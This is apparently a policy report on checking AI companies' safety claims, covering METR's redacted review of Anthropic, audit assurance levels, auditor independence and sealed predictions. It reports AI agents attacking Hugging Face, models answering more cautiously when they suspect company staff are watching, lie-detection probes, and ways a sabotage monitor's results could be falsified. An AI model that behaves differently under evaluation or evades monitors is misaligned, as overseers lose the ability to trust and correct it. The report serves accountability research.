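While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. In a version of the filing from before METR's report, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

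The company based this decision on its general pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had seen in current ones. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

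It makes sense to count expectations, because benchmark scores show how productive research was some time ago, and a company that waits for a clear doubling in its scores will respond late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share, and Anthropic does not specify in its filing which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

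The decision also does not prove that the August claim was false. That claim covered models up to 15 July, and Anthropic's forecasts may have changed since then. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that the threshold had been crossed by early November. This is compatible with most researchers' view that it had not been crossed in July. The August wording was misleading mainly because Anthropic knew that the judgment was a close one and did not tell the public.

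Self-interest could have biased Anthropic's estimates in either direction, because rapid acceleration alarms regulators but attracts investors. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was planning what could be the biggest share offering ever. Readers therefore have reason to want more of the evidence, whichever bias they expect.

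### Would the redacted evidence help rivals?

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

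Some of the evidence would probably help competitors a great deal. Figures for how much computing power Anthropic uses for each part of training, and what it gets in return, could save a rival months of expensive experiments. If AI development is already moving dangerously fast, helping more companies speed up would also be bad for everyone else, so Anthropic's argument for confidentiality is more than an excuse to protect its profits.

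The need to keep information from rivals is a less convincing reason for withholding the other evidence. A rival would learn little about how to train a model from a rough range for Anthropic's forecasts or a general description of why METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic may have good reasons for withholding even these, but outsiders cannot tell, because some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. Anthropic could also promise to publish the evidence after a year or two, when it would be much less useful to rivals.

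A company can also let someone else check a report without publishing it. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic asking for the full report and the basis for the redactions. White replied on 4 December that Anthropic could provide neither the unredacted report nor the missing information. White called METR's conclusions serious and said the company broadly agreed with them. White also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and described this as a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

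Byrne (2026) replied the same day and narrowed the request to a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

That criticism is a little harsh on a company that invited METR in and let it publish an alarming conclusion, but Byrne is right about confidentiality. The evidence can speed up other developers only if it reaches them. Anthropic had already shown it to METR's staff, so the company evidently trusts some outsiders to keep its secrets.

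Anthropic could show the report to two or three specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute, with which it already works on the safety and security of its models, rather than to a parliamentary committee. Any of the committee's members or staff might leak the report, and few of them could judge whether a measurement from reinforcement learning supports METR's estimate of 80 percent. The specialists could tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from the redacted evidence and whether the redactions are reasonable, without disclosing the evidence.

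Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should also ask for the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be much harder to refuse than Byrne's letters. But it might make other companies reluctant to give evaluators this much access, unless legislators could demand the same evidence from companies that had never invited an evaluator.

### How far can readers rely on METR?

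METR largely examined the right system. The claim was about a whole company's rate of progress, so the system included models that the public could not use, and METR had their scores and internal release dates. However, its review of the July models came out almost four months after 15 July. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic could have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months.

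METR had unusually complete evidence for an outside assessment. It could ask for more when something was missing, and in about fifteen interviews, employees could mention things the data did not show. But METR had the equivalent of only two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, which limited how much it could read. Anthropic could also decline requests, so METR may have missed something important even if it knew what to ask for.

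The authenticity of the scores is a more serious weakness, because METR did not run the unreleased models itself. If someone at Anthropic had altered those models' scores, METR might have noticed a conflict with the training records or with what staff said, but it could not have repeated the tests. Nothing suggests that anyone altered the scores. The public index gives some independent support to the scores of released models. METR could strengthen its next assessment considerably by running a few benchmarks on an unreleased model.

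The inference that Anthropic's progress has accelerated is fairly sound, since Epoch AI's public index also suggests acceleration. The inference that it has doubled is much weaker, as METR acknowledged. Readers have the least reason to be confident about how much of the acceleration AI caused, because there is another plausible explanation and they cannot see METR's response to it.

METR's report corrected the misleading impression that Anthropic's public wording had left in August. It also described every redaction important to its conclusions and included a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some summaries of the findings were less careful. Chan and Huamani opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out METR's range of uncertainty. Mowshowitz gave the range of 1.3 to 3 but called it a confidence interval,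 although METR had said only that figures near either end would not have surprised it.

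## How much does an auditor's favourable opinion tell the public?

Most people who hear about a report as technical as METR's on Anthropic will never read it. Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem by condensing months of work into a short opinion with standard wording, which investors can use without seeing the company's records. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do something similar for AI companies' safety claims. Sam Altman told a conference in November that an outside opinion on safety work would be "increasingly important and valuable", according to NPR. The value of such an opinion depends mainly on how often the auditor would approve a false claim.

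### What an audit opinion contains

An audit opinion is an auditor's formal conclusion about whether a claim meets stated criteria. Accounting rules provide the criteria for a company's accounts, but no such rules exist for the hypothetical sabotage monitor. The developer and the auditor would first have to agree on what counts as a sabotage attempt, how quickly the monitor must catch it and which version of the coding model it has to watch. An auditor using loose criteria could honestly approve a claim that an auditor using stricter criteria would reject on the same evidence.

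The auditor also states a level of assurance, which is how much confidence its work justifies. Most industries use two levels. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states its conclusion positively, for example that the monitor caught at least 95 percent of the attempts. Limited assurance takes less work, and the auditor says only that it found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong. This is weaker support for the claim, because an auditor who checks less is more likely to miss a problem, but a hurried reader may not notice the difference.

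An auditor gives a clean opinion if the evidence supports the claim, and a qualified opinion if it does so except for a specific problem, such as a month of missing logs. The auditor gives an adverse opinion if the claim is seriously wrong, for instance because the monitor actually caught 82 percent. If the developer withholds so much that the auditor cannot judge, the auditor gives no opinion, which accountants call a disclaimer and which does not imply even mild approval. A publicly listed company has to publish its auditor's opinion even if it is embarrassing, whereas an AI developer may be able to end a voluntary audit that is going badly.

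METR does not use these categories, and its May 2026 review of Anthropic's case on automated research would not fit any one of them. The review resembled an adverse opinion on Anthropic's argument but a clean opinion on its claim. An AI auditor should therefore state whether it is approving the argument or the claim.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues divide assurance for AI into four levels. Auditors at higher levels get more access and rely less on what the company tells them.

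| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can catch | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, including its written reasoning; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
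| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; interviews across several teams | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety and security | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
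| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice; full access for several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A January 2026 paper recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It counted METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the earliest AAL-1 audits, but acknowledged that some other fields would not call such a limited review an audit. It estimated that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. If companies and funders invested heavily, it said, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though both dates were uncertain.

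METR's work inside Anthropic this autumn had many features of AAL-2, including computing records, interviews and almost three months of access. But an AAL-2 auditor is supposed to reproduce a sample of the company's internal tests, and METR did not run the unreleased models. So the best recent example of privileged access falls somewhat short of the level that Brundage and colleagues wanted leading companies to reach soon.

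In the invented milestone, an AAL-2 auditor would compare statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models, so it should notice that the developer tested the monitor on a July checkpoint that nobody uses any more. It would also have a good chance of finding the three poor test runs that the developer withheld. An AAL-1 auditor takes the developer's statements largely at face value and might miss both problems.

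The table with 70 relabelled results is harder to detect, because somebody falsified it. If an AAL-2 auditor reran 100 of the 500 attempts, the monitor would catch about 82 of them instead of the expected 96, and the auditor would investigate the difference. But a developer willing to relabel results might also supply a better monitor for the rerun. AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a reader who doubts the company's honesty needs an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit.

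More access does not by itself fix a bad test, such as one made up mostly of crude sabotage attempts. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to choose their own measures. They also want each published report to state its scope, level of assurance and reasoning, because a company that advertises a favourable opinion without stating the level of assurance encourages readers to assume the highest.

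An auditor can also judge one system correctly but misjudge the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this mistake "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines a well-behaved flagship product while a riskier system runs elsewhere, as Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms did.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose readers think a certain kind of safety claim has a 70 percent chance of being true before anyone audits it. Out of 1,000 such claims, 700 are true and 300 are false. Two auditors each examine all 1,000 claims, and each passes 95 percent of the true ones, or 665.

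The lenient auditor also passes 60 percent of the false claims, or 180. Of the 845 claims it passes, 665 are true, so a pass raises a reader's confidence from 70 percent to about 79 percent. The strict auditor passes only 10 percent of the false claims, or 30. Of the 695 claims it passes, 665 are true, so its pass raises confidence to about 96 percent.

How much a pass tells the public depends on how reliably the auditor fails false claims. The two auditors treat true claims identically and differ only in how they treat false ones. The lenient auditor could not make up the difference by getting better at recognising true claims. Even if it passed all 700 of them, its pass would raise confidence only to just under 80 percent.

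An auditor's pass rate doesn't show how well it separates true claims from false ones. The lenient auditor in the example passes about 85 percent of claims. The strict one would also pass about 85 percent if its clients were more honest, with 88 percent of their claims true. To tell the two apart, someone has to check how each auditor handles claims known to be false, for example by planting errors in the evidence or asking a second team to repeat some of the auditor's work.

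A strict auditor's pass is also weaker evidence if the company shopped around for it. Suppose a company takes a false claim to five strict auditors and publishes only a favourable opinion. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, the claim has about a 41 percent chance of passing at least once. A reader who sees one pass and knows that companies do this should be only about 85 percent confident that the claim is true, instead of 96 percent. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent such shopping. Publicly announcing each audit before it begins would also help, because readers could then ask about audits that produced no published opinion.

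### What gives an auditor the power to fail a claim?

OpenAI allowed an outside investigation after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions they had agreed on with the company in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use this case to show how little authority an auditor may have, even after a serious incident. They then measure what auditors gain from access to a model's internals, data from queries to the model, and computing power.

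The researchers simulate the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answer. At the next level it also receives the raw scores or word probabilities behind the answer, and after that the activity of the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its computation. The researchers vary the number of queries and the size of the probe separately to find which combinations produce equally good audits. If many queries with little access work as well as a few queries with a lot of access, an auditor can substitute one for the other.

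The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people on average. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. More data and a larger probe helped more than deeper access did. A developer that wants to keep its model's internals secret could therefore reasonably offer this kind of auditor more queries instead.

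In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced a model's real response with its response to a different input, and the probe had to detect the swap in 1,500 small classifiers. Access to the hidden layers was decisive, and the early layers helped most, probably because they retain more information about the original input. This task is the closest to the problem of checking that evidence is authentic. It suggests that when an auditor is worried about deception, more queries are a poor substitute for access.

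The third task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, but further layers added little, and more data and computing power helped modestly. Deeper access did not always help the probe detect kinds of lies it had not been trained on, though more computing power still did. This matters for safety audits because the most dangerous deception may not resemble any that auditors have studied.

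These results show that "more access" is too simple a demand, and the method could help auditors decide what to ask for. But a regulator cannot use the results to work out exactly how much access to demand. The first two tasks used very small models, and unlike real auditors, the researchers knew the right answers. A cleverer probe might also achieve more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues say researchers could extend the method to documents and logs, which would make it much more relevant to claims about a company's practices.

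Even good access has limited value if the model behaves differently for the auditor. In August, Transluce reported that models adapt their behaviour to the person they think they are talking to. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. A model may mistake an embedded evaluator with a company login for an employee. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both samples and tests.

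### What happened when pollution auditors stopped depending on their clients

An auditor with plenty of access may still choose not to report what it finds. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants.

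About half of the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system in which the regulator assigned auditors at random, so a plant could no longer choose a friendly one. A central fund, rather than the plant, paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent teams returned to the plants to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

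Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the false reports resulted from the auditors' incentives rather than from a lack of skill or unusually dishonest staff.

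Honest audits gave the regulator more accurate information and also led the plants to reduce their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Before the reform, a favourable audit raised the chance that a plant met the particulate limit from 41 percent to 44 percent at most. Out of every 100 plants, 41 met the limit and 93 passed the audit, and the 44 percent assumes that all seven that failed had exceeded the limit. If the 80 percent fall in false reports applied equally to particulates, and compliant plants still passed, a pass under the new system would have raised the chance to about 80 percent.

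AI developers usually choose their own auditors, sometimes pay them and can decline to invite them back, which gives the auditors a conflict of interest. Companies or governments could pay auditors from a common fund without revealing any secrets. Assigning auditors at random would be harder because only a handful of organisations are qualified and each has different expertise, but a regulator could still choose at random between two or three suitable ones.

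Re-checks are harder to transfer to AI. A second team can measure smoke from the same chimney with a similar instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. For AI, a second team could rerun some of the monitor's 500 tests. But if METR estimates that AI caused 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration and another team estimates 40 percent, nobody can easily tell which estimate is wrong. Paying auditors for accuracy would be risky in such cases, because they might learn to agree with whoever did the re-checks.

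Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure pollution and mainly needed a reason to report it honestly. AI auditors may be honest and still miss a model's hidden goals, because nobody has a reliable test for them. Better incentives would encourage auditors to look harder but wouldn't give them such a test. The Gujarat experiment also introduced several changes together, so it does not show which of them reduced false reports the most. A government that copied only the central fund could not count on the same 80 percent fall.

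### Are today's evaluators independent?

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. AI Evaluator Forum's broader test also rules out "other significant commercial business" between the evaluator and the company. METR, Accenture and Goodfire each have ties to a company they evaluate, but the ties differ in kind and seriousness.

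Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in September that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic. The first reason is that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR has disclosed. METR has also disclosed that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

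The second reason is money. METR does not take cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which those companies sell the use of their models. Gyges thinks these tokens are worth millions of dollars. METR also recently received $10 million from a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that this money was always likely to end up at METR but admits to having no proof.

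METR disclosed its social ties itself, and it uses its free tokens for research, so it does not profit from them as it would from a fee. These facts partly address doubts about its independence, but its conduct is stronger evidence. In May it called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate, and in November it published a conclusion about acceleration that was more alarming than Anthropic's public statement. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed in their October review that they had made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but had not changed any conclusions.

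This record is good evidence that METR can reject a company's argument. It is weaker evidence that METR would reject the company's most important claim, because METR agreed in each of its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage and automated-research reports that the catastrophic risk was low. It may have agreed because the risk was low, but people who share a profession, an office building and many friends may also share assumptions about which risks are acceptable. Disclosing those ties does not remove the assumptions, so someone outside that social circle should review some of the same evidence.

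Embedding auditors in a company may strengthen such ties. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it difficult to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are no more use to them than none. Auditors may therefore lose some independence through the same conversations that inform them. Rotating them between companies would reduce this problem, but they would know less about how each company works.

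On 18 September, the day the Forum published its test, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for this. The two companies also do other business together. In December 2025, they announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it.

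A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. This arrangement appears to clearly fail the Forum's test. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but size does not offer much protection. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work outside the audit. This was less than 1 percent of Andersen's revenue, but the partners who handled the account had a great deal to lose by offending Enron.

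Anthropic says it chose Accenture because a firm that helps many businesses and governments use AI knows how they use it in practice. That knowledge helps in testing safeguards, but it comes from the same business that creates the conflict of interest. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and says that pooled or government funding would be better. Until such funding exists, readers should treat Accenture's favourable findings roughly as they would a supplier's report, and give more weight to any unfavourable ones.

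The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times this summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. It became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors instead. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also backs Goodfire.

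Turning down a $5 billion offer is stronger evidence of independence than most evaluators could ever give. But OpenAI or another AI company might make a new offer, and a start-up's owners have reason to stay on good terms with possible buyers. OpenAI's protocols for assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. These could help when individual assessors change jobs, but it is hard to see how they would deal with the possible sale of a whole company.

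The purpose of Goodfire's work matters even more, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work and is glad that OpenAI is getting the help, and he seems right on both counts. Goodfire could make OpenAI's models considerably safer without deciding whether any of OpenAI's public claims is true, so its involvement should not count as a favourable audit.

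### Too few people can do the work

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match each role in the development team, because auditors cannot audit a role they do not understand. An auditor without a specialist in reinforcement learning might approve a training process with an obvious flaw. A gap in expertise would make an auditor less likely to reject false claims, just as a conflict of interest would, and would be harder for readers to notice.

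Gyges says that METR has about 35 employees, of whom only a small fraction evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. AI companies compete for the same specialists and can usually pay them much more. Money alone will not quickly solve the shortage of evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or about $400 million a year between them. Even if every audit cost $10 million a year, this would pay for 40 at a time, far more than existing teams could staff.

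Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialist subcontractors, so that no single organisation needs every skill, and that auditors should automate as much routine testing as they can. They also want an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. If it also planted errors and repeated samples of their tests, as the independent teams did with pollution readings in Gujarat, it could tell the public how often each auditor passes false claims.

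Stricter rules on independence would at first worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. Many of the people who best understand how companies train frontier models work at those companies or have recently left. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. A two-year wait would weaken old loyalties, but the auditor's knowledge of training methods would be two years old. For now, a shorter wait combined with a ban on auditing one's former employer would probably be better.

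## Can a sealed prediction show that a milestone was met?

Audits need experts, and there are too few of them, but anyone can check part of a claim about a milestone, namely what the developer said it would achieve and when it said so. If the prediction is confidential, the developer can seal it by recording it in a form that nobody else can read yet and that the developer cannot change later. Scientists have sealed their claims for four centuries, and most of the ways to cheat date back about as far.

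### Anagrams and sealed letters

In August 1610, Galileo sent out an anagram. In November he revealed the solution, a Latin sentence meaning that he had observed the highest planet, Saturn, to be triple. If a rival had announced the same discovery in September, Galileo could have shown that he had made it first. Biagioli's *From ciphers to confidentiality* (2012), a history of such methods, notes that recipients of these anagrams only had to witness the date, so they did not have to understand astronomy.

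The same letters can spell more than one sentence. The astronomer Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters of Galileo's anagram into a message about moons of Mars. Mars does have two moons, which astronomers first saw in 1877, so an unscrupulous sender could have used one anagram to claim either discovery. The anagram proved when Galileo had made his claim, but not that the claim was true. He had said that Saturn was triple, but it has rings.

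In 1675, the English scientist Robert Hooke published a list of discoveries, four of them as anagrams. One was "ceiiinosssttuv", which he later revealed as *ut tensio, sic vis*, the law that a spring's force is proportional to its stretch. According to Biagioli, Hooke never explained some of the others, and nobody could make him.

Since 1735, the French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed letters, recorded the date and stored them. The inventor Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville deposited two in 1857 about a machine for recording sound. In 1860, after learning that others were working on the problem, he asked the Academy to open them, and the letters helped establish that he had been first, as The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission* recounts.

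The Academy received more than 18,000 sealed letters between 1735 and 2012, and depositors had only a small fraction opened or returned, according to Pour la Science (2013). In 1903 and 1904 the physicist René Blondlot published 14 notes on "N-rays", a kind of radiation that turned out not to exist. Before publishing four of them, he had deposited sealed letters with very similar titles. Neither he nor any of his colleagues who had sealed letters about N-rays asked the Academy to open them, though the letters might now be famous evidence of foresight if N-rays had been real.

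### How a cryptographic commitment works

A cryptographic commitment serves the same purpose as an anagram but commits its author to a single text. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code called a hash. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash or to find two texts with the same hash.

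Suppose the developer in the invented milestone does not want rivals to know what it is aiming for. It could seal its prediction like this:

1. In January, it writes: "On 1 September, our monitor will catch at least 95 percent of the sabotage attempts in the agreed test."
2. It uses software to generate a long random string and adds this to the end of the sentence.
3. It runs the sentence and the string through a hash function such as SHA-256, which always gives 64 characters. Say the result begins with 9b2e41.
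4. It publishes the hash somewhere that it cannot backdate, such as a newspaper or several independent archives.
5. In September, it publishes the sentence and the random string. Anyone can run them through the same function and check that the result is the hash from January.

If the monitor caught only 91 percent and the developer changed "95" to "90" in the sentence, the hash would no longer match. Cryptographers call this property binding, because the developer cannot open the commitment to a different text. The other property, hiding, means that nobody can learn the text from the hash before the developer opens the commitment.

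The random string keeps the prediction secret. If the developer sealed only the word "yes" or "no", a rival could hash both words and see which one matched. A longer sentence is not much safer if its form is easy to guess. With 100 possible percentages and 12 possible months, there are 1,200 versions of the sentence, and a laptop could try them all in well under a second. A random string of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. A machine trying a trillion per second would need roughly ten billion billion years to try them all for a single version of the sentence.

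A successful opening proves that the text existed when the developer published the hash and has not changed since, but not that the developer measured the outcome honestly. If someone at the company relabels 70 missed attempts as caught, the monitor will appear to have met the sealed target, and the hash will still match. Proving that a result came from a particular secret model takes different tools.

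The developer may also have known the result before it sealed the prediction. A published hash shows only that the prediction was written before the result was announced, and the test may have been run earlier. Suppose the developer privately ran the test in January, scored 96 percent, and then sealed a prediction of at least 95. The prediction would turn out to be correct in September, but readers could not infer from it whether the safety plan had worked in the meantime.

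### Three ways to cheat with a sealed prediction

A developer can seal a vague prediction. "Our monitor will reliably detect sabotage" could describe a monitor that catches 70 percent of attempts or one that catches 99 percent. Readers can object to vague wording in a public prediction immediately, but they have to wait until a sealed one is opened, when the developer already knows which interpretation it prefers.

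Even a numerical prediction is not enough if the developer can choose how to count. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reanalysed one medical trial using eight definitions of bleeding. The estimated odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a large effect, to 0.94, almost no effect. Similarly, if the sabotage monitor raised the alarm an hour after the coding model had deleted the files, the developer could count that attempt as caught or as missed, whichever helped its case.

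A developer can also leave a prediction sealed, as Hooke did. Readers then know that something was sealed, as they would with a redaction, but not whether it is a failed safety target, a trade secret or a blank page.

Sealing many predictions and opening only the ones that come true is the most misleading trick, because every opened prediction is genuine. Suppose a developer seals 20 independent predictions, each with a 10 percent chance of coming true. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 percent, so the developer has an 88 percent chance of at least one success and a 61 percent chance of two or more. It opens only the successes, and readers who don't know about the rest conclude that it can foresee unlikely results.

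The developer can even guarantee a correct prediction by sealing ten predictions about the same test, one for each range from 0–10 percent to 90–100 percent, and then opening only the one that turns out to be right. Hashes take almost no effort to make, so this trick takes less work than running a test four times and reporting the best run.

### How to stop selective opening

A numbered public register would let readers see how many predictions a developer had sealed. The developer would have to declare beforehand that only predictions in that register count, since otherwise it could keep other sealed predictions elsewhere. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes sealed tests for AI systems that do research, has a similar rule. Under that rule, every audit an evaluator starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it, so the evaluator cannot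 quietly discard failures.

A count of the predictions does not ensure that they are opened, so each entry also needs an opening date. If an entry is still sealed after that date, readers should treat the prediction as wrong, so that the developer gains nothing by hiding a failure.

The register also needs a scoring rule, because a list of hits and misses does not show how confident the developer was. A common one is the Brier score. The developer gives each prediction a probability, and the prediction's score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25.

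Suppose the developer with 20 unlikely predictions had claimed to be 90 percent sure of each, and two came true. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible), each success scores 0.01 and each failure 0.81, so the developer's average over all 20 is 0.73. If it opens only the two successes, its average is 0.01. Scoring each unopened prediction as 1 raises that average to 0.90. An honest forecaster who had given each of the 20 a probability of 10 percent would have averaged 0.09.

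A developer could still get an excellent score by predicting things that were almost certain to happen. Outsiders should therefore choose at least some of the questions, and an independent forecaster should answer the same questions as the developer. If the developer and the forecaster are both 99 percent sure that a model will pass an easy test, the developer's correct prediction shows no special understanding of its model.

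### A hash or a trustee?

Unlike these rules, escrow allows a sealed text to be opened even if its owner refuses to reveal it. The developer deposits the text with a trustee, who opens it when stated conditions are met.

| | Published hash | Escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the text early | Only the developer | The trustee, and anyone who steals the text from it |
| Can the developer change the text? | No | Only with the trustee's help |
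| Can the developer keep it closed? | Yes, by withholding the text or the random string | No, unless the agreement lets it withdraw the deposit |
| Who can catch vague wording beforehand | Nobody outside the company | The trustee, if it may read the text |
| What readers have to trust | The hash function and the date of publication | The trustee's honesty, security and independence |

The French Academy of Sciences' sealed letters are only a weak form of escrow, because under the Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), authors can take their letters back unopened, and the Academy opens the rest only after a century. But its limit of two letters per author per year would work very well for AI developers, because it makes it hard to seal 20 guesses and wait for one to come true.

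A developer should use both methods together. It publishes the hash and gives the trustee the text and the random string. The trustee immediately checks that they match the hash, so the developer cannot deposit a blank page. After that, the trustee cannot alter the text without readers noticing, and the developer cannot stop the trustee from releasing it. If the developer worries about leaks, it can encrypt the text and split the key among three trustees so that it takes any two of them to decrypt it.

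### What happened when scientists fixed their predictions in advance

Psychologists have tested whether committing to a plan changes the results people publish. In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's questions and methods before the researchers collect data. If the plan is good, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

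Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis each paper tested in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports. Researchers were not randomly assigned to the two formats, and some may choose a registered report because they doubt the hypothesis. But the gap is so large that it is hard to believe the ordinary papers gave a complete picture of what psychologists had found.

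Committing to a plan without a promise to publish seems to do much less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 studies that had plans posted in advance with 193 similar studies that did not. It excluded registered reports. The studies with plans usually had larger samples, but they did not have a lower share of positive results. This suggests that much of the benefit of registered reports may come from the journal's review of the plan and promise to publish, and not from the date stamp, which is all a hash supplies.

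Researchers also often depart from their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of 385 planned studies of brain activity. At the time, only 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of those followed their plans fully. The psychologist who led the analysis thought most of the researchers were short of time rather than dishonest. An AI developer might drift from its plan for the same reason, so the rules should count a test that was never run as a failure.

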